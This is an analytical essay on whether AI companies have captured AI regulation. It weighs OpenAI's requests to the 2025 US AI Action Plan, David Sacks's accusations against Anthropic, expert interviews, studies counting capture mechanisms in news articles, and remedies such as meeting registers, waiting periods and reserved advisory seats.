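### OpenAI's submission and the AI Action Plan

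The duty to consider comments does not apply to a White House strategy. In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and more than 10,000 people and organisations replied. OpenAI sent its proposals in March, and the White House published the plan on 23 July.

| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Relief from them for developers that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | An instruction to agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award some funds |
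| Copyright | Protection for training on copyrighted works | Nothing |
| Exports | Federal help to spread American AI abroad and limit China's influence | Export packages of American chips, models and software for allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls |
| Infrastructure | More power, faster permits and new ways to finance construction | Faster permits, federal land for data centres and a stronger electricity grid |
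| Government use | Easier purchasing of AI by federal agencies | A common purchasing system and wider access to AI for federal staff |

The plan gave OpenAI much of what it wanted on exports, infrastructure and government use, but these were the subjects on which others most shared its aims. Trump had already ordered officials in January to write a plan that would secure American dominance in AI, and President Biden had offered federal land for data centres before leaving office. Google also asked for more energy and help with exports in its submission. OpenAI may have supplied arguments or details, but the plan's general direction did not depend on the company.

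OpenAI had less success with the two requests that would have helped it most against its opponents. The plan threatened states' funding but did not try to override their AI laws, probably because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 three weeks earlier to drop a ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. On copyright, Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book they used, but the written plan left the subject out. American courts were still deciding whether training on them without paying was lawful.

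Officials did not explain which of the 10,000 comments had shaped the plan, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's requests with the result but cannot tell how the requests affected it. The submission was only one of the company's channels to the administration. In January, before the consultation opened, Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House to announce the Stargate data centres, an opportunity that most other commenters did not have.

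## Does the record amount to regulatory capture?

Access such as Altman's place beside Trump at the Stargate announcement leads critics to accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that policy serves the industry at the public's expense. The critics disagree about what the companies want. Some think the companies have kept governments from regulating AI. Others, including David Sacks, think the companies most vocal about safety want strict rules to shut out rivals. Defenders of close contact reject both charges, arguing that governments need what the companies know and still make the decisions themselves.

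### The charge that companies block rules

Many people want stricter regulation of AI. In a British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72% said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with it. Yet Britain has no law on the most powerful models, the White House accord of September 2026 is not binding, and the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk AI systems. Critics blame this on the industry's greater resources. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them.

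This argument does not depend on bribery, or even on agreement among the companies. Where there is no law, a company that dislikes a proposal only has to delay it, and one well-placed opponent may be enough to do that. Companies can also welcome regulation in principle and then fight each bill. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest companies document and review a narrow class of advanced models. The US government had by then agreed to let industry expertise guide its approach to AI, but much of the industry fought even this limited bill. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

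Election money may also deter lawmakers. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

### The charge that companies want to shut out rivals

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

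In Dickinson's theory of regulatory capture, a few large companies lobby hard for a rule that keeps out competitors because they gain a lot from it, while the cost is spread thinly over the public. Future start-ups cannot lobby against the rule because they do not exist yet. Dickinson also warns that large companies may try to get their existing practices written into law, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues the same. A company that lobbies for such a rule may still sincerely fear the dangers it describes, since the rule can protect both the public and the company's market share.

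Sacks goes further and doubts that the fears are sincere. In September 2026 he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Proof of orchestration would be evidence of intent, but his suggestion alone is not. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and start-ups would gain from lighter rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture for this reason, and name Andreessen Horowitz among the accusers.

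The companies' public statements cannot settle whether this is regulatory capture, because a company might well ask for strict limits out of either fear or self-interest. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits, and concluded that the companies did not trust themselves or each other. OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies wanted to "block new competitors".

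Sacks prefers product liability, which makes a company pay when its product causes harm, to a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Dickinson also prefers general laws that predate AI. Neither approach would create a new AI regulator that the industry could capture. But liability works mainly after the harm has occurred, and no company could pay for the worst disasters that Amodei describes.

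### The defence of close contact

Wei and colleagues worry about capture but regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company, so a lawmaker who refused to hear them would have missed the useful information too.

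Governments also have powers that no company can match. The US government made Anthropic's newest models unavailable with one letter, and Trump demanded a share of Nvidia's sales to China. Frequent contact has not always made politicians friendlier. In October, Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". The month before, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described the executives' warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

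This is good evidence that companies asking for rules do not control the government. It is much weaker evidence against the charge that companies block rules, because a company that wanted no rules would welcome a government that refuses to make them. A president can also punish one company and still accept the industry's general view of regulation.

### What evidence would separate the two charges

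The two charges predict different behaviour and different laws.

| | If companies want to block rules | If companies want to shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in private | Fewer duties, later dates, voluntary codes | Licences and tests that cost a lot at any size |
| Exemptions for small developers | Little objection | Opposition, because the exemptions let rivals in |
| Likely critics | Campaigners and unions | Start-ups and their investors |
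| Result if they succeed | Weak, late or missing laws | Strict laws, then fewer new competitors |

Whether a rule favours large companies depends largely on which developers it covers. Suppose a licence costs every company $10 million in tests, staff and legal fees. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. But if the licence applies only to models that cost $1 billion to train, it adds just 1% to a cost that already keeps almost everyone out. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs".

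The companies that Sacks suspects have mostly asked for rules of this narrower kind. In 2023 Altman told senators that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers and small-scale researchers (Leach 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 is also for frontier developers. A company trying to keep out start-ups should want rules that burden small developers too. But a company could still support narrower rules to burden a large rival that spends less on safety, so these examples do not rule out a more limited version of Sacks's charge.

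Private requests are better evidence than public ones. In a paper sent to EU officials in 2022, which a journalist later published, OpenAI asked for fewer duties, not for barriers against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to protect them from competition. This concession is significant because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, and the contrary claim could have supported its case.

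The White House's unpublished testing framework fits Sacks's theory better, since it favours the companies that know its contents. But the testing is voluntary, and nobody has shown that the large developers asked for the secrecy. To check the theory properly, researchers would need a strict law that had been in force for several years. They could then compare the number and funding of new developers before and after the law, and with those in countries without such a law.

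### How companies exert influence, according to experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, research and civil society. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The experts named six channels most often.

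| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies define the problem, for example as a race with China, or offer their own practices as a model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives make their case at private meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or publicise only good examples |
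| Status | 7 | Politicians defer to executives as experts or want to be seen with them |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles or host events with news organisations |

The counts show how many interviews each channel came up in, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting may rank first partly because the category is so broad. It includes telling officials which harms to worry about, choosing how to measure them, and shifting a political argument to technical details. The former congressional staffer compared the last tactic to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily.

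Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to limit competition, and two of them, including the economist, were doubtful. The other doubter said that AI companies had no market to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That argument is no longer persuasive, given Anthropic's expected valuation.

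Most also thought that industry had not captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They said so before Trump's return to office and the events of 2025 and 2026, so their opinion cannot settle the question now. Accusations of capture can also be used for lobbying, and Wei and colleagues warn that premature ones can do harm. They cite research on Boston, where claims that the industry had captured its regulators helped to justify deregulating taxis and ride-hailing.

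### Counting reports of capture

Birhane and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure on other companies, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that they and other experts had built while discussing regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the last negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

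Two researchers read each article separately and marked every mechanism they thought it described. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. For example, one had marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic pressure on the government, but they removed that label because the article reported no threat. This left 249 instances, about two and a half per article.

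Each instance in the total means that an article described a certain kind of conduct, not that a government changed a rule because of it. One event can also count twice. If a company broke copyright law while insisting that it had complied, the researchers could record it as both disregarding the law and misinterpreting it. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or complaining of unfair rules, fall far short of control over a regulator.

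The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they urge governments to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than this count can support. The list is still useful for investigating a particular decision, because it includes conduct that a register of meetings would not record.

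### Hearings and safety tools

Leach examined agenda-setting in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas recurred in 15 hours of testimony: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to lead it to protect American values. Senators sometimes repeated the first idea without the witnesses' caution. Altman said AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

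Leach argues that such ideas made strict regulation seem impossible or un-American. Blumenthal did say of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." But the senators also heard from people outside the industry. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them clearly worked for technology companies, and another five had mixed or former ties to the industry. Two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for a pause. Russell, an academic, also gave the most extravagant estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion. Senators may have held these beliefs before the hearings, and taking AI's promise seriously was not necessarily a mistake, given how much AI has advanced since then.

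In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) extend the argument to technology, arguing that companies use tools for privacy, fairness and safety to influence the law as well as to reduce harm. One of their examples is federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices, which send back only changes to the model. A company could use it to protect privacy and then argue that data protection law should not apply, because the company never collected the data. Companies could use tests for dangerous abilities in a similar way, by offering their own results as a reason not to require independent tests.

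This argument matters for the defence of close contact because officials often meet companies to discuss these tools. But a tool that helps a company avoid a law may still protect people. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the tool displaced a rule that would have protected people better.

### How strong the case for capture is

Carpenter and Moss's definition first requires stating what the public interest was, which is especially hard in AI. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone worried about innovation may therefore consider a delay good policy even if it looks like capture to someone worried about safety.

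There is better evidence of what companies pushed for. Where drafts or private requests have become public, as with the EU's AI Act and Trump's order of June 2026, companies mostly asked for fewer duties, later dates or shorter reviews, and got some of what they wanted. This supports the charge that companies try to weaken rules and sometimes succeed. It does not show that they control AI policy as a whole, because governments often had their own reasons and several times refused company requests.

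Sacks's charge has less support, since the companies he accuses have not obtained the federal law they asked for. Even if their motives were as he describes, they would have attempted capture without achieving it. His warning would become more important if Congress passed a licensing law, particularly one that applied to small developers.

### Meeting registers and waiting periods

Many proposed remedies are borrowed from older industries, but there is little evidence that they work. Birhane and colleagues draw on the tobacco, drug and oil industries, and admit that campaigns to hold those industries to account have often fallen short.

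A fuller meeting register would list contacts with advisers as well as ministers, including phone calls and dinners, and record what each company asked for. If officials published entries in time, other groups could answer a request before the government acted on it. Keeping the register would take staff time, and some conversations might become less frank or move to places it did not cover. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and an employee of an EU think tank expected disclosing meetings to help only slightly. Another expert was more hopeful about the American laws on lobbyists and foreign agents, and thought they worked because the authorities enforced them strictly. British departments face no comparable pressure to describe a meeting fully.

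Waiting periods stop officials from taking certain industry jobs, or from lobbying their former colleagues, for some time after they leave. One interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. A waiting period would have removed the suspicion that the aide arranged this, though the extra representative does not prove it.

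The main drawback of a long ban on industry jobs is that experts may refuse government work if they cannot return to the industry afterwards. One interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts are independent of the companies. The mixed research that von Knebel reviews also suggests that, if companies prefer to hire tough regulators, a long ban might remove a reason to be tough. A ban only on lobbying would do less damage, since an engineer could still return to technical work. It would still need enforcement, and an interviewee told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often do not know the AI industry well enough to judge a conflict of interest.

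### Public expertise and independent money

Governments with their own experts can check what companies tell them. Another interviewee said that violations of old rules, such as Facebook letting advertisers target housing advertisements by race, sometimes went on for ten years because enforcement agencies neither understood the technology nor had the staff to deal with it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has experts but no legal power to block a product. The history of medicines shows that expertise works best with such power behind it. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. The company that wanted to sell it pressed her repeatedly, but it could not go ahead without the agency's approval. The drug caused thousands of birth defects in other countries.

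Expert staff are expensive because AI companies compete for the same people, and they may change policy in unexpected ways. The former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical knowledge were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could mean better rules or more deference to industry. The risk of deference is greater when companies pay for the staff, as some have done in Congress. Expertise does not necessarily prevent deference to famous executives, and many interviewees thought no specific remedy would do much about this kind of cultural influence.

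Independent funding is supposed to make universities, think tanks and auditors less dependent on AI companies, as public expertise does for governments. Public grants and shared computers would let researchers study large models without asking a company for help. A common fund could pay auditors, so that they did not depend on the company they were judging. Birhane and colleagues cite research showing that tobacco and other industries used funding to steer scientific conclusions in their favour. Dependence on AI companies is also common among their critics. At a conference on AI ethics, one interviewee asked a small circle of people, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

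Company money does not silence everyone, however. Birhane and colleagues presented their paper at the same conference, which they say large technology companies sponsor. Independent donors also have opinions, and several foundations that support work on the harms of technology helped fund the laboratory behind that paper. A mix of funders would probably be safer than any single source, but computing power for the largest models may cost more than governments and foundations are willing to pay.

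### Guaranteed seats for other groups

Governments could reserve places for unions, consumer groups and independent researchers on advisory boards and in standards bodies. These groups would need to join before the public consultation to influence the first draft of a law. A policy executive at an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before officials write that draft may be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like. The OECD also recommends involving a wide range of interests to prevent capture, according to Birhane and colleagues.

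More participants can slow a policy, and a small charity may not have the staff to fill the seat it is offered. Somebody must also decide which groups deserve a seat. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies. Any of them could try to use a regulator to protect itself. A lawyers' association with a guaranteed seat, for example, might argue for limits on AI legal advice that do more to protect its members than their clients.

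A seat on an advisory board also gives a group no power if officials can ignore its advice. Birhane and colleagues describe a case in which outside pressure worked. In 2021 campaigners organised publicly against the drug companies and helped persuade the US government to change its position on a temporary waiver of patent rules for COVID-19 products.
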